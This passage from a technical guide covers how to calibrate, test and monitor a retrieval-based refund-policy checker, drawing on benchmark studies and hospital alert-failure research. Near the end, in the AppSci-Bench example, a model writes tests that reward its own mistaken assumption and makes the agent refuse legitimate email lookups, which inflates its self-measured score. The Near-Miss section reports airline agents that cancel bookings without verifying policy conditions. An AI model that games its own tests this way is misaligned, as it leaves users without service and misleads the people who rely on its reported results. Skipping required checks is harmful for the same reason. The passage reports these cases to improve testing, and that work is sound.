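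A fixed similarity threshold of 0.50 removed 35% of the text and kept an average of 76% of the relevant snippets. The conformal filter also uses a similarity threshold and removed the same amount of text, so the difference in how many relevant snippets were kept is puzzling. Averaging may explain part of it, since the 76% is an average over queries and the conformal target applies to snippets. A query with many relevant snippets therefore counts for more in the conformal figure.

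It also matters whether the guarantee covers every applicable rule or only at least one, since retrieving Rule P alone would satisfy the weaker version. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared the two on factual claims that had several supporting passages. A threshold calibrated to include at least one supporting passage did so for 92.1% of claims but included every supporting passage for only 45.7%. Calibrating for every passage raised the share of claims with all their supporting passages to 91.6% and increased the average set from 3.3 to 8.3 passages.

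*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) describes its conformal threshold in two ways. The first, a claim about recall, is that the threshold keeps correct passages with a chosen probability. The second, a claim about precision, is that a passage above the threshold comes from the right source with that probability. Calibrating on correct passages supports only the recall claim.

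These filters can work only with text that the search has found. When Jenkins and Cardei connected their method to a live keyword search, the search returned no supporting passage for 176 of 194 claims. For 142 claims, it returned no evidence on either side, yet the system gave a verdict on every claim. A policy checker does much the same when it passes a refund after retrieving five irrelevant rules.

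Many search systems use a fast retriever to collect candidates and a slower model to rerank them. *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate risk limit for each stage. In its basic method, the first-stage limit holds for any number of labelled queries, but the second-stage limit is guaranteed only as that number grows very large.

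### Shifts, lucky draws and bad labels

Requests often stop being exchangeable when the shop's business changes. If the shop calibrates in March, its labelled refunds will include few Christmas presents. Jenkins and Cardei found that even parts of the same dataset can differ too much to be exchangeable. When they kept claims in their original order, coverage for one type of passage was 67.3%, against a target of 80%. Shuffling the claims narrowed the gap for supporting passages, probably because neighbouring claims concerned related Wikipedia pages. Calibrating on one dataset and testing on another gave 77.9% coverage, against a target of 90%.

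If the shop knows how the mix of requests has changed, it can give more weight to labelled requests of the kinds that are now more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that correct weights restore the guarantee. But weights can't help with a new rule that none of the labels mention, or with customers who change their wording to get past the checker. In either case, the shop would have to label new requests and choose k again.

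Even with exchangeable requests, the limit holds only on average over many possible sets of labelled requests, so the loss may exceed it with the one set the shop has. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), a conformal method met its target on only about 60% of data splits, which is consistent with its guarantee. A stricter method, Learn then Test, keeps the loss within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over the random selection of the labelled set.

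Checking 500 requests against 400 rules takes 200,000 judgements. At ten seconds each, that would take a person about 556 hours, so the shop might use a language model instead. Chakraborty and colleagues used one and reviewed 10% of the labels by hand. But in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, the model judge missed 9 of 28 unsupported claims, which made the calibration labels too lenient.

Wrong labels distort the measured miss rate most when the labeller and the retriever overlook the same rules. A labeller who sees only "method 4471", for example, will overlook Rule D just as the retriever does. Suppose the labels leave out 10% of the applicable rules, and the retriever misses half of those because they are hard to recognise. If it misses 4.8% of the labelled rules, its true miss rate is about 0.9 × 4.8% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.3%.

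The shop also has to choose its retriever before it looks at the labels. If it tries 20 retrievers on the same 500 requests and keeps the best, that retriever may have scored highest partly by luck, and the guarantee no longer holds. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari impose the same condition on audits, but they allow a shop to test several retrievers if it plans to do so in advance.

### An average that lets every violation through

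Limiting the expected loss to 5% may not prevent false passes. In the earlier example, only 200 of the shop's 10,000 requests violate a rule. Suppose the search misses the violated prohibition in all 200 but finds every other relevant rule. If each of these 200 requests has one permission and one prohibition, its loss is 1/2, and the average loss over all 10,000 requests is 1%. The search stays well within the 5% limit even though the checker passes all 200 violations.

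The shop can avoid this by calibrating only on requests that violate a rule and counting only missed prohibitions. The limit then applies to violations, but the labels become much harder to collect. At a violation rate of 2%, the shop would have to examine about 25,000 random requests to find 500 violations.

Averages hide similar failures in other searches. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to find the right tool among 3,251. A list of the five top-ranked tools included the right one for 64.7% of queries, compared with 61.9% for lists of varying length. But the five-tool list failed on every query whose right tool ranked between 6th and 20th.

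Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, measured the problem in software that speeds up embedding search by skipping some comparisons. Indexes tuned to an average recall of 99% fell below 99% on between 5% and 19% of ordinary queries. Loh and Lee built an index that uses a random rotation of the embeddings to limit the chance of low recall on each query. Recall here covers only the embeddings nearest to the query, so even a perfect search will miss Rule D if it isn't among them. With only 400 rules, the shop can compare the query with every embedding anyway.

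The average loss may not show at all that the search misses a rare rule. Suppose a rule applies to one request in 1,000 and the search never finds it. A random set of 500 labelled requests has a 61% chance of including none to which the rule applies, and even over all requests, missing the rule adds at most 0.1% to the average loss. The failure of the amiodarone alert was hidden in a similar way because some patients still had the old drug code.

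The shop could set a separate limit for each rule, using only requests to which that rule applies. With α = 0.05, each rule needs at least 19 such requests, and with exactly 19 the search has to find the rule in all 19. If a rule applies once in 1,000 requests, the shop would have to fully label about 19,000 requests from ordinary traffic to collect that many.

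## Testing a checker for missed rules

A rule that applies to one request in 1,000 rarely turns up in a random sample, so staff can write requests that the rule applies to and see whether the search finds it. These tests can show which rules the checker misses, which the shop needs to know before it can fix the problem. They can't measure how often the checker misses rules in practice, because the written requests aren't a random sample of real ones.

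### Right verdicts without the right rules

The simplest test compares the checker's verdict with the correct one. It doesn't detect many failed searches, because a checker can reach the right verdict without finding the rule that matters. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on Sam's Visa 90 days after the purchase. The search finds Rule P but misses Rule D, which forbids paying a card that the customer didn't use for the purchase. The checker rejects the refund because 90 days exceeds Rule P's limit, and the test records a success. The same can happen with an approval. When Rule X, the exception for closed cards, lifts Rule D, a checker that misses both rules still reaches the correct verdict.

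*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar kind of luck in AI agents at a simulated airline. The airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. In some runs, a customer says they booked that morning, and the agent cancels without checking the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct, but the agent would also have cancelled an old booking for a customer who lied.

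To find these cases, the researchers replayed the checks the agent should have made. They used ToolGuard, existing software that turns the airline's written policy into a short program for each tool that changes a booking. For every change an agent made, they ran the matching program on the same booking. Whenever the program needed a fact, such as the booking date, they searched earlier in the run for a lookup that would have given the agent that fact. If they found none and the final database was still correct, they counted a near miss.

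Six models attempted 50 tasks four times each. Near misses made up 4% to 8.5% of all runs, or 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent used a tool that changes bookings. The check the agents most often missed was whether a new flight was available. The near-miss rate had no clear relationship with the rate of outright violations, so a team can't estimate one from the other.

The results depend heavily on the code that searches the earlier part of the run. One researcher reviewed about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all of these labels, while code written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave rates of 17% and 20% because it often missed lookups the agent had made. The replay also can't show that an agent skipped a rule if ToolGuard left that rule out.

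These agents had the airline's policy in their instructions, so failed searches didn't cause the skipped checks. The shop can still apply the same idea by recording which rules the judge received for each test request, and counting a correct verdict as a success only if the judge received every applicable rule.

Scoring the steps as well as the result can sharply lower pass rates. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated industries. In one task, a customer reports a bank error by phone. If the bank wants written confirmation, US rules require it to tell the customer so and give an address. An agent can file the dispute correctly without telling the customer either of these things. In banking, 94.3% of runs ended with the right outcome, but only 5.7% (8 of 140) also passed every check on the process. Across all six industries,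 the figures were 69.3% and 13.8%.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues use "false-pass" for a run with the right outcome but a failed process. This differs from a checker approving a violation, and process failures include much more than missed rules. The agents received policy instructions for each task, and their failures included doing steps in the wrong order and leaving out a notice. In 47 of the 466 false-pass runs, the agent broke a rule about the order of two insurance lookups, which was one of the most common failures. That rule came from an institution's own workflow, and the cited regulations don't require it.

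The size of the gap also depends on what the graders decide to check. When GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, the share of its runs that passed on both counts fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Almost all of the drop came from checks that penalise direct submission, and without those checks the share was 18.3%. An overly strict grading model probably doesn't explain the low process scores, because it passed 33 of the 120 runs that an expert also reviewed, while the expert passed only 27. However, all of those runs came from one agent, and the researchers had used them to refine the grading.

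### Requests for every rule

To find missed rules, the shop needs several requests that each rule applies to, along with close requests that it doesn't apply to. For Rule D, they might look like this:

| Request | Does Rule D apply? |
|---|---|
| "Refund the jacket to my partner's card." | Yes |
| "Can you put it on Sam's Visa?" | Yes |
| "Send it to method 4471." (Payment records show that this is Sam's card.) | Yes |
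| "Put it back on Sam's Visa." (The customer paid with Sam's Visa.) | No |
| "Sam's Visa got declined, so I paid with mine. Refund that one." | No |

The last two requests share words with the second but differ in the fact that determines whether Rule D applies. The search can return Rule D for them without harm, because the judge can still reject it as irrelevant. These requests test whether the judge does so. They also prevent the shop from getting a perfect score by blocking every refund that mentions another person's card.

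Some test requests should involve several rules at once. Rule D might rank third when it is the only rule that applies but sixth when others apply too, which would leave it out of the five rules retrieved. Other requests, such as a change of delivery address, should have no applicable rule, to test whether the checker reports a no-match result.

The shop should then report recall separately for each rule. Suppose the average over all 400 rules is 95%. The search may find every rule 95% of the time, or it may find 380 rules every time and the other 20 never:

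(380 × 100% + 20 × 0%) / 400 = 95%

In the second case, the checker can't enforce 20 of the shop's rules, and the average doesn't show this. Averaging over requests can make the checker look even better. Suppose 10,000 requests have two applicable rules each, making 20,000 request-rule pairs, and each of the 20 lost rules applies to only ten requests. Missing those rules every time means missing 200 of the 20,000 pairs, so recall is 99%.

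Ten requests per rule are enough to expose a rule that the search never finds, since it will score 0 out of 10. If the results are independent, a rule with a true recall of 95% will score 5 or lower less than once in 10,000 tests. Scores of 6 or 7 are harder to interpret, because even if all 400 rules had a recall of 95%, four or five would score 7 or lower by chance. The shop should retest rules with these scores on new requests before rewriting anything.

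Published results for guard models show how much such scores can vary between categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) gives the share of violating requests that each model caught in 16 categories based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. LLM Guard caught 75.6% on average, ranging from 93.8% in its best category to 37.4% in its worst. Llama Guard 3 caught 62.1% in one category and none in two others. These scores measure verdicts rather than searches, but an average would also hide the categories where a retriever does badly.

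Per-rule scores also cover only the rules on the list. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) compares two ways of checking agents that work with medical records. The policy had 88 rules, and other researchers had written guardrails by hand for 23 of them. On those 23 rules, the guardrails cut the share of runs with a violation from 23.0% to zero. Automatically generated checks that covered more of the policy found violations in 57.7% of runs without the guardrails and 55.7% with them.

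### Saying the same thing differently

A rewording test changes the words of a request but keeps the facts, so the same rules should apply. If the checker applies Rule D to "my partner's card" but its search doesn't return the rule for "Sam's Visa", one of the two results is wrong. The shop can detect this without deciding in advance which rules apply. It should compare only the rules the judge considers applicable, because changes in which irrelevant rules the search returns are harmless.

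Changing one thing at a time helps locate the weakness. Staff can replace a word with a synonym, a change that badly hurt keyword search in tests by Weller and colleagues. They can also misspell the name of the card, move it to a message five turns earlier, or put it inside a long story about the jacket. If the search finds Rule D in every version except the one with the earlier message, the description of the request is probably at fault, and a better embedding model won't help.

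A careless rewording can change the facts. If a language model turns "Sam's Visa" into "my Visa", Rule D no longer applies and the search is right to leave it out. The test should keep the card numbers, dates and amounts in a fixed record and vary only the customer's message. Staff can also deliberately change one fact while keeping the wording almost the same, which should change the applicable rules.

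Rewording the request can't reveal a rule that the search misses every time. If the payment tool shows only "method 4471" and the customer never says whose card it is, the checker will give the same wrong result for all five versions of the request.

### Deleting a rule

A deletion test removes one rule from the library and runs the same request again. If the rule decided the verdict, the verdict should change. For a request that breaks only Rule D, the results mean roughly this:

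| With Rule D | Without Rule D | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Approve | The checker found Rule D and used it. |
| Reject | Reject | The judge misapplied another rule or didn't rely on the rules at all. |
| Approve | Approve | The search missed Rule D, or the judge misread it. |
| Approve | Reject | The deletion made room for another rule that the judge misapplied, or the judge is inconsistent. |

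Many judges seem not to rely on their rules. *LPG* reports a deletion test on three models that received a full list of rules. The researchers removed only the rules that each request violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B gave that verdict in 64% of cases, and a version of it that reasons first did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to enforce custom policies, did so in only 36%.

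*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a sharper test of LPG-4B, the guard model from the LPG work. In 200 violating cases, the researchers replaced the violated rule with one that permits the same behaviour, and kept the other rules and their order unchanged. The verdict flipped in only 7.1% of cases.

A judge like this might reject an obviously dishonest request even without the relevant rule, so a test made up of such requests could make a broken retriever appear to work. A refund to a partner's card is a much better test because it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know Rule D.

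Deletion can also reveal faults in the test itself. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, ask language models to build AI agents for simulated businesses, then score those agents against labelled cases. A label is a fair target only if it follows from the policy documents that the builder can get. The researchers checked this as follows:

1. A model lists the individual rules in the documents and quotes the source of each one. The researchers check the quotes against the documents.
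2. A judge model receives all the rules, the facts of a case and the label. It decides whether the label follows from the rules, contradicts them, or concerns something on which they are silent. It also lists the rules that the label needs.
3. The researchers remove the listed rules and ask the judge again, for up to three rounds. Repeating the step can uncover other rules that support the same label.
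4. As a control, they remove the same number of random rules instead.

A label depends on the rules the judge listed if it follows from the full set, no longer follows when those rules are removed, and still follows when random rules are removed instead. Without the random-removal control, a judge that changes its answer whenever the text changes would also appear to depend on the listed rules.

The label followed from the policy for 59 of 60 invoices and 34 of 50 customer calls, but for only 28 of 50 contracts in a compliance review. The contract labels came from an older legal dataset that defines some terms more broadly than the policy does, so an agent that applied the policy perfectly could be marked wrong on some of the other 22 contracts. The judge or the extracted rules may also be wrong about some of the 22. The counts of labels that followed from the policy could also be too high,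 because the judge could see the labels and might have found justifications for doubtful ones.

The shop could run the same check on its indexed rules. If staff are sure the checker should reject the jacket refund, but no indexed rule supports a rejection, Rule D is missing from the index.

### Testing the tests

With ten matching requests and ten close ones for each of 400 rules, the shop has 8,000 test requests. It still doesn't know whether they would catch a fault. Mutation testing checks this by adding faults on purpose.

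*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) applied the method to policies written in XACML, the forerunner of ACAL. Their software makes many copies of a policy, called mutants, each with one fault. It runs the test requests on the original and on each mutant. If any request gets a different decision from a mutant than from the original, the tests have "killed" that mutant. One of their 11 kinds of fault swaps Permit and Deny. Another changes a rule's target so that the rule never applies, which has the same effect as a search that never finds the rule.

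They also measured rule coverage, the share of rules that help to decide at least one test request. A fault in a rule that no test touches can't show up in the results. For a policy with 15 rules, 50 random requests touched none of the rules and killed none of the 82 mutants. Another program generated one request for each rule, and those 15 requests killed 79 of the mutants.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that tests will catch faults. For another policy, 50 random requests covered all five rules but killed only 65 of 148 mutants. Some of the surviving mutants may have been impossible to kill because their faults didn't change the decision on any request. A request can also cover a rule without its decision depending on that rule, as when a second rule would lead to the same decision. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) includes a kind of mutant designed to test the default decision,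 which matters only when no rule matches the request.

For a checker that searches, the shop could add faults like these:

- removing one rule from the index
- dropping the card number from the description of the request
- separating Rule X from Rule D
- returning an empty list from the finance index

Each fault should make at least one test fail. If removing Rule D from the index changes no test result, either no test depends on Rule D or the search never finds it even when it is indexed. The record of rules the judge received will show which is true. Removing each of the 400 rules in turn and rerunning its ten matching requests takes 4,000 checks.

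Final scores are a poor way to detect these faults. In a related exercise, Yu, Zhang and colleagues took 35 of CXBENCH's automatic checks that had each failed at least once and removed them one at a time. Across six of the seven models, only three removals increased any model's number of fully successful runs. The other 32 left those totals unchanged because the runs that failed those checks also failed something else. The shop should therefore compare both the verdicts and the results for each rule before and after the fault.

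### Is it the search or the judge?

When the checker approves a violation, the shop needs to know whether to fix the retriever or the judge. It can find out by giving the same judge the same requests with four different sets of rules. The table shows made-up results for 200 requests that each violate a rule.

| Rules the judge receives | Violations caught |
|---|---|
| The applicable rules | 180 |
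| The rules the search returned | 125 |
| Random rules | 30 |
| None | 20 |

Even when given the applicable rules, the judge misses 20 violations, and improving the search won't recover those. It misses another 55 when it relies on the search, so the search is the first thing to fix. If the second row had been 175, the search would be nearly good enough and the judge would be the larger problem. If it had been 35, the search would be hardly better than picking rules at random. If the judge had caught 170 violations with no rules, the requests would be too obvious to test the search.

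The correct verdict stays the same in all four rows, because a rule that the judge doesn't receive is still in force. In a deletion test, the rule no longer exists, so the correct verdict changes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also varies the policy that a safety model receives but scores the model against all the rules. One of its conditions supplies only general safety guidance. A similar fifth row for the shop, with an instruction such as "be careful with payments", would show how much the judge can achieve through caution alone.

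The comparison is fair only if the lists are of similar length. Two applicable rules are easier to read than five search results, so the shop should pad the first list with irrelevant rules that the search returned. It can also isolate the effect of misses by adding only the missing applicable rules to the search results. The shop should run legitimate requests too, since a judge that rejects everything would catch all 200 violations in every row.

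A small difference between the first two rows doesn't prove that the search finds the right rules. In the airline test by Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein, the top search result was usually the wrong statement but worked almost as well as the right one. The shop should record both the judge's verdict and whether the search found each applicable rule.

### Who decides which rules apply

Most of these tests require deciding in advance which rules apply to each request. In access control, software can do this. *An automated model-based test oracle for access control systems* (2018) presents a program that turns an XACML policy into a graph of how the policy evaluates requests, which testers can use to work out the expected answers automatically. Rule D would also be easy to evaluate in code. People have to decide whether rules that need judgement apply.

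The shop's finance team knows what Rule D is for, and its customer-service staff know what customers ask for. Both should see the payment records as well as the customer's message, and neither should start from the rules that the search returned. The pairs of rules and requests in the test shouldn't come from an embedding search either, because the test would then lack the pairs that such a search tends to miss.

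To measure recall for Rule D, staff only have to confirm that Rule D applies to its ten matching requests, without judging the other 399 rules. At a minute per request, checking all 8,000 requests takes about 133 hours.

If two people label the same requests separately, their disagreements will point to vague rules. If they disagree about whether store credit is an "instrument", for example, the finance team can settle the question and rewrite the rule. For CXBENCH, three senior software engineers reviewed when each rule applies and settled disagreements by discussion and voting. This makes the labels more consistent, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out that it isn't independent legal validation.

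Poor labels can make a checker look much worse than it is. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduced PolicyGuardBench, a test with about 60,000 cases, each pairing a policy with a record of an agent's actions. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) re-examines 12,000 of these cases. The researchers could tell from the record whether the agent had complied, and agreed with the label, in only 4,640 of them. In another 207, the record contradicted the label. Their guard model appeared to miss 505 violations in the full set, but only four were among the 4,640 clear cases. Before the shop blames its checker for a miss, it should confirm that the facts in the test request settle whether the rule applies.

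The wording of the test requests can bias the results in the checker's favour. A person or model that has just read Rule D will tend to write "refund this to an instrument I didn't use for the purchase". That request shares most of its words with the rule, so even a keyword search will find the rule. Ten requests like this would give Rule D a recall of 100%, even if the checker misses the rule when real customers write "put it on Sam's Visa".

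It is better to give the writer only the facts, which are that the customer paid with one card and wants the money put on Sam's. Someone who has never read Rule D can then write the message, and another person can confirm that the rule applies. Old emails and chats are even better where they exist, though they will contain few examples of rare rules. Some requests should also come from past disputes and the original manuals, so that the tests can reveal rules that nobody indexed.

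The builder of a checker shouldn't be the only one to write its tests. In AppSci-Bench, models wrote their own tests for the agents they built, and in 86 of 132 builds the agent scored at least 99% on them. Srivastava and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5, while building a banking agent, wrongly assumed that the agent couldn't look up customers by email. GPT-5.5 wrote a test that rewarded the agent for asking for a customer ID instead, then changed the agent to refuse email lookups. The agent's score on GPT-5.5's tests rose from 78.5% to 100%, but in one trial on the researchers' own cases it succeeded in only 5 of 97.

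## Noticing missed rules in a running system

Tests can't anticipate everything that changes after launch, so a running system also needs ways to reveal new faults. Customer complaints are the usual way. They reveal refunds that the checker wrongly blocks, but the customer who got the jacket refund on a partner's card has no reason to complain.

In hospital alert systems, the same mistake can either produce an unwanted alert or suppress a needed one. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in which alerts and similar tools mishandled the way patients take a drug. For example, one alert recommended monitoring blood levels of cyclosporine in patients using it as eye drops for dry eyes. Transplant patients, who take the drug by mouth or by drip, need this monitoring, but patients using the drops do not.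 Doctors dismissed the alert with comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital corrected it. Comments also exposed two of the other faults, which involved antibiotic eye drops and anaesthetics applied to the skin.

The same mistake hid an alert meant to appear for smokers who weren't taking a drug to help them quit. The alert identified those drugs by ingredient, and one of the ingredients was varenicline, which is taken as a pill to stop smoking. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the hospital's software automatically added it to the list of drugs for quitting. The software then counted smokers who used the spray as taking a drug to quit, so the alert stopped appearing for them. One of the researchers found the fault after he happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and decided to check his organisation's drug lists.

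Complaints don't help if nobody passes them on. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, where the amiodarone alert failed, Wright and colleagues found that users often knew about faults while software developers and safety leaders mostly didn't. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, researchers at Partners HealthCare found five faults by chance after a student noticed odd comments on dismissed alerts. The shop should read its customers' complaints too, but they will mostly reveal missed permissions and exceptions, such as Rule X. To find missed prohibitions, it has to look at refunds that nobody complained about.

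### What to record for each decision

A log that contains only the verdict and the reason for it would give no hint that the checker missed Rule D, the ban on paying a card that the customer didn't use for the purchase. A more useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the jacket |
|---|---|
| Description used for the search | Refund jacket, bought 20 days ago, to partner's card |
| Rules sent to the judge | Rule P (0.82) and four rules on exchanges and gift cards (about 0.70) |
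| Next in the ranking | Rule D (0.64) |
| Rules found applicable | Rule P |
| Basis for the pass | A permission, Rule P |
| Versions | Library 212, embedding model 3, k = 5 |

A reviewer can now see that Rule D came sixth and only just missed the cut-off. The shop can easily log the scores of all 400 rules, since a log of only the next few would leave out Rule D when it ranked 150th. At four bytes per score, that takes 1,600 bytes per request, or 16 megabytes for 10,000 requests. Once staff discover that the search misses Rule D, they can look up where it ranked for every past refund and find other cases to check.

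A pass based on a permission needs different follow-up from a pass with no matching rule. If the share of passes with no matching rule suddenly rises from 2% to 6%, part of the index may be missing. The jacket refund wouldn't raise that share, because the search found a permission.

ACAL, the access-control draft from OASIS, has an optional feature that covers part of this record. The enforcement point can ask for a list of the policies that applied, and a system that supports the feature must include every applicable policy, even one whose effect differed from the final decision. The list may also include policies that didn't apply, so a system can meet the specification by returning every policy in force, and a reviewer then can't tell which ones applied. If the decision is NotApplicable, the list must be empty, so it can't show which policies the system considered and ruled out. The list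 also names only whole policies, so if Rules P and D belong to the same policy, it looks the same whether or not Rule D applied.

Version numbers are easy to leave out, but without them investigators struggle to work out what went wrong. Wright and colleagues ran into this when they investigated the failed alert for lead tests in two-year-olds. Staff were supposed to record every rule change in a database, but it had no entry for this rule since 2006. An automatic log existed, but a software fault had made it unreliable. The team could see how the rule had changed only after restoring backup tapes from before and after the failure.

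### Counting how often each rule fires

A rule in the shop's checker "fires" when the judge finds it applicable. A sudden drop in firings can reveal a lost rule, even if nobody knows which requests the rule should have applied to.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for faults in 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon, using up to five years of data. One of them looked at a graph of each alert's history and picked out 21 with unusual changes. The team then searched edit histories and work logs and talked to staff. They confirmed four faults, found innocent explanations for eight of the changes, and couldn't explain the other nine. They suspected some of those nine were faults too, but old changes were hard to trace because edits in this system overwrote the earlier version of a rule.

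Nobody at the hospital had noticed any of the four faults. Three of them stopped alerts from appearing:

- An alert about a blood thinner depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy put the real drug on the list, and doctors who ordered that didn't trigger the alert.
- An alert about flu vaccination had to be switched on by hand each season. The analyst responsible was on leave both times it stayed off.
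- An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses, covered only one clinic. The hospital then discontinued that clinic's entry in its computer system.

The fourth alert began to appear about twice as often after somebody edited it, although the edit should have made it less frequent.

Four faults in 8,300 alert-months (one alert running for one month) is about one per 2,075. At that rate, the shop's 400 rules would develop two or three faults a year. The true rate could be higher, because the graphs show only faults that visibly changed how often an alert fired.

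Kassakian and colleagues also tested control charts, which can detect some unusual counts automatically. A control chart sets limits three standard deviations above and below the usual count and flags any count outside them. It also flags certain patterns, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. Only 154 of the alerts had a stable enough history for this method. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 unusual alerts in that group, along with 44 that had looked normal on the graphs, so the shop should expect many false alarms. The researchers found the flu alert by eye, and it was easiest to recognise from the missing seasonal peaks.

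More elaborate methods don't all find the same faults. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, ran six models on four alerts already known to have failed. Five models detected the faults in the lead-test alert and a vaccination alert, while the sixth detected the fault in the amiodarone alert.

The faults a review can find also depend on what it counts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt users' work at the Mayo Clinic. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of three of the eleven were rising sharply, including one about isolating infectious patients. Its logic hadn't changed, but the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to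 wear masks. The review was designed to reduce interruptions, so it counted only alerts that appeared and that users overrode, and its data would not have included an alert that had stopped appearing.

The shop should therefore go through its list of 400 rules and count how often the search returned each one and how often the judge found it applicable, including rules with a count of zero. If the search returns Rule D as often as before but the judge finds it applicable less often, the search probably isn't the cause of the drop. Dividing both counts by the number of payment requests would keep a quiet week from looking like a fault.

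### How long a silence has to last

A rule that hasn't fired for a while may be lost, or no request may have needed it. If a rule fires at an average rate of r per day and the firings are independent, the probability of none in t days is

e^(−r × t)

For a rule that usually fires four times a day, the probability of no firings in two days is e^(−8), or about 0.03%, so staff should investigate. For a rule that usually fires once a month, the probability of no firings in two months is e^(−2), or about 14%, which is too likely to suggest a problem. The table shows how long each rule must go without firing before the probability of that gap falls below 0.1%, which takes about seven expected firings.

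| Usual frequency | Silence needed |
|---|---|
| Four times a day | 2 days |
| Once a week | 7 weeks |
| Once a month | 7 months |
| Once a year | 7 years |

Even a 0.03% probability produces false alarms across a large library. If all 400 rules fired an average of four times a day and the shop checked every day for two-day silences, it would get about 49 false alarms a year, or roughly one a week. In practice it would get more, because requests drop at weekends and tend to come in clusters.

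An ordinary control chart can fail to flag a rule that has stopped firing completely. For counts like these, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, so a rule that fires four times a day has a lower limit of 4 − 3 × 2, or −2, and a count of zero is still above it. The average has to exceed nine before a single zero falls below the limit. The shop could use weekly totals instead, which would average 28 for this rule, but it would have to wait up to a week for each one.

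Partial losses take longer to detect. If the search starts to miss Rule D in 30% of the cases where it applies, the drop in firings reaches three standard deviations only after about 100 expected firings. At that point the expected drop is 30, and the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10. Reaching 100 expected firings takes 25 days at four a day and more than eight years at one a month.

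Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, reduced the delay by removing the weekly pattern first. Their method then compares the average before and after each possible change within the last 14 days. On alerts with known changes, it was faster than the older methods they tested. But when they simulated a rise of a fifth or a fall of a sixth, no method did much better than random guessing. A two-week window would also be poor at finding a decline as slow as the amiodarone alert's.

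Firing counts can't reveal a miss that has been there from the start. If the search has never matched "Sam's Visa" with Rule D, the rule's usual count already excludes those requests, so the graph shows no drop.

### Planting requests with a known answer

For rare rules, the shop can make its own test requests instead of waiting for customers. Every night, a program could use a test account to request a refund to a card that didn't pay for the purchase. The checker should reject the request under Rule D. If it approves the refund or doesn't list Rule D as applicable, staff would know the next morning. With one test request per rule each night, the shop would notice within a day if the checker completely stopped finding a rule that applies about once a year, instead of after several years.

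At the token prices assumed earlier, 400 such checks would cost less than a dollar a night. The requests have to pass through the same search, index and judge as real ones. Only the enforcement point should be able to identify them as tests, so it can stop any payment. The shop also has to exclude the tests from its firing counts, or a rule that no longer works for customers could appear to fire every day.

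The amiodarone fault was found in much this way, though by accident. The alert still worked for patients with the old drug code, so a test patient with that code would probably have triggered it every day and hidden the fault. The shop should create a new test purchase each time, with the payment methods and codes that a new customer would get.

Planted requests work best as a signal that something has changed. Sending the same request every night reveals little about recall, because an unchanged search will return the same rules each time. The shop can learn more by rotating through the reworded requests it wrote for testing before launch. Developers of a hospital system for kidney-transplant patients also used cases with known answers to test their system before launch. According to *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice*, the system first caught 76% of the drug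 problems it should have caught in fictitious and real patients, then all of them after the team fixed the bugs. Such tests, like planted requests, cover only the cases that the testers thought to include.

### Re-checking a sample of passes

The shop can find misses that nobody thought to test for by checking a random sample of passes against the whole library. In the earlier example with 70% recall, 60 of the 9,860 passes were wrong. A sample of 500 would contain three of them on average, and the chance of it containing none is about 5%. If the second check is reliable, the shop can also use the sample to estimate how many violations are getting through, though a small sample gives an imprecise estimate.

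A language model that reads all 400 rules isn't a reliable second check by itself. The models that Yu, Li and colleagues tested cited only 40% to 73% of the rules they needed from a pool of 200. If the second check recognises 60% of the false passes, it will find about two in the sample of 500, and the chance of finding none rises to 16%. Asking the model which rules apply, 20 rules at a time, may work better and costs about 6 cents per pass, or $29 for the sample.

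At that price, re-checking all 9,860 passes would cost about $560, much less than the assumed $5,000 cost of one violation. If the batched check proves accurate, the shop should run it on every refund before paying. Sampling makes more sense for checks that are too slow to run on every refund, such as having staff read the whole conversation and the payment records. At ten minutes each, 500 passes would take one person about 83 hours.

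The second check also needs to go back to the original facts, because a description that gives the card only as "method 4471" would lead to the same false pass. Reviewers should look up the card themselves, and they shouldn't see the first verdict until they have decided which rules apply.

Sampling is slow to find a lost rule that affects only one request a month. If the shop gets 10,000 requests a month and re-checks 500 of the passes, each false pass has about a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the average wait is around 20 months. If the shop already knows about the rule, planted requests would find the fault overnight. The shop can also sample large payments and passes with no matching rule more heavily, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of false passes.

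### When to test again

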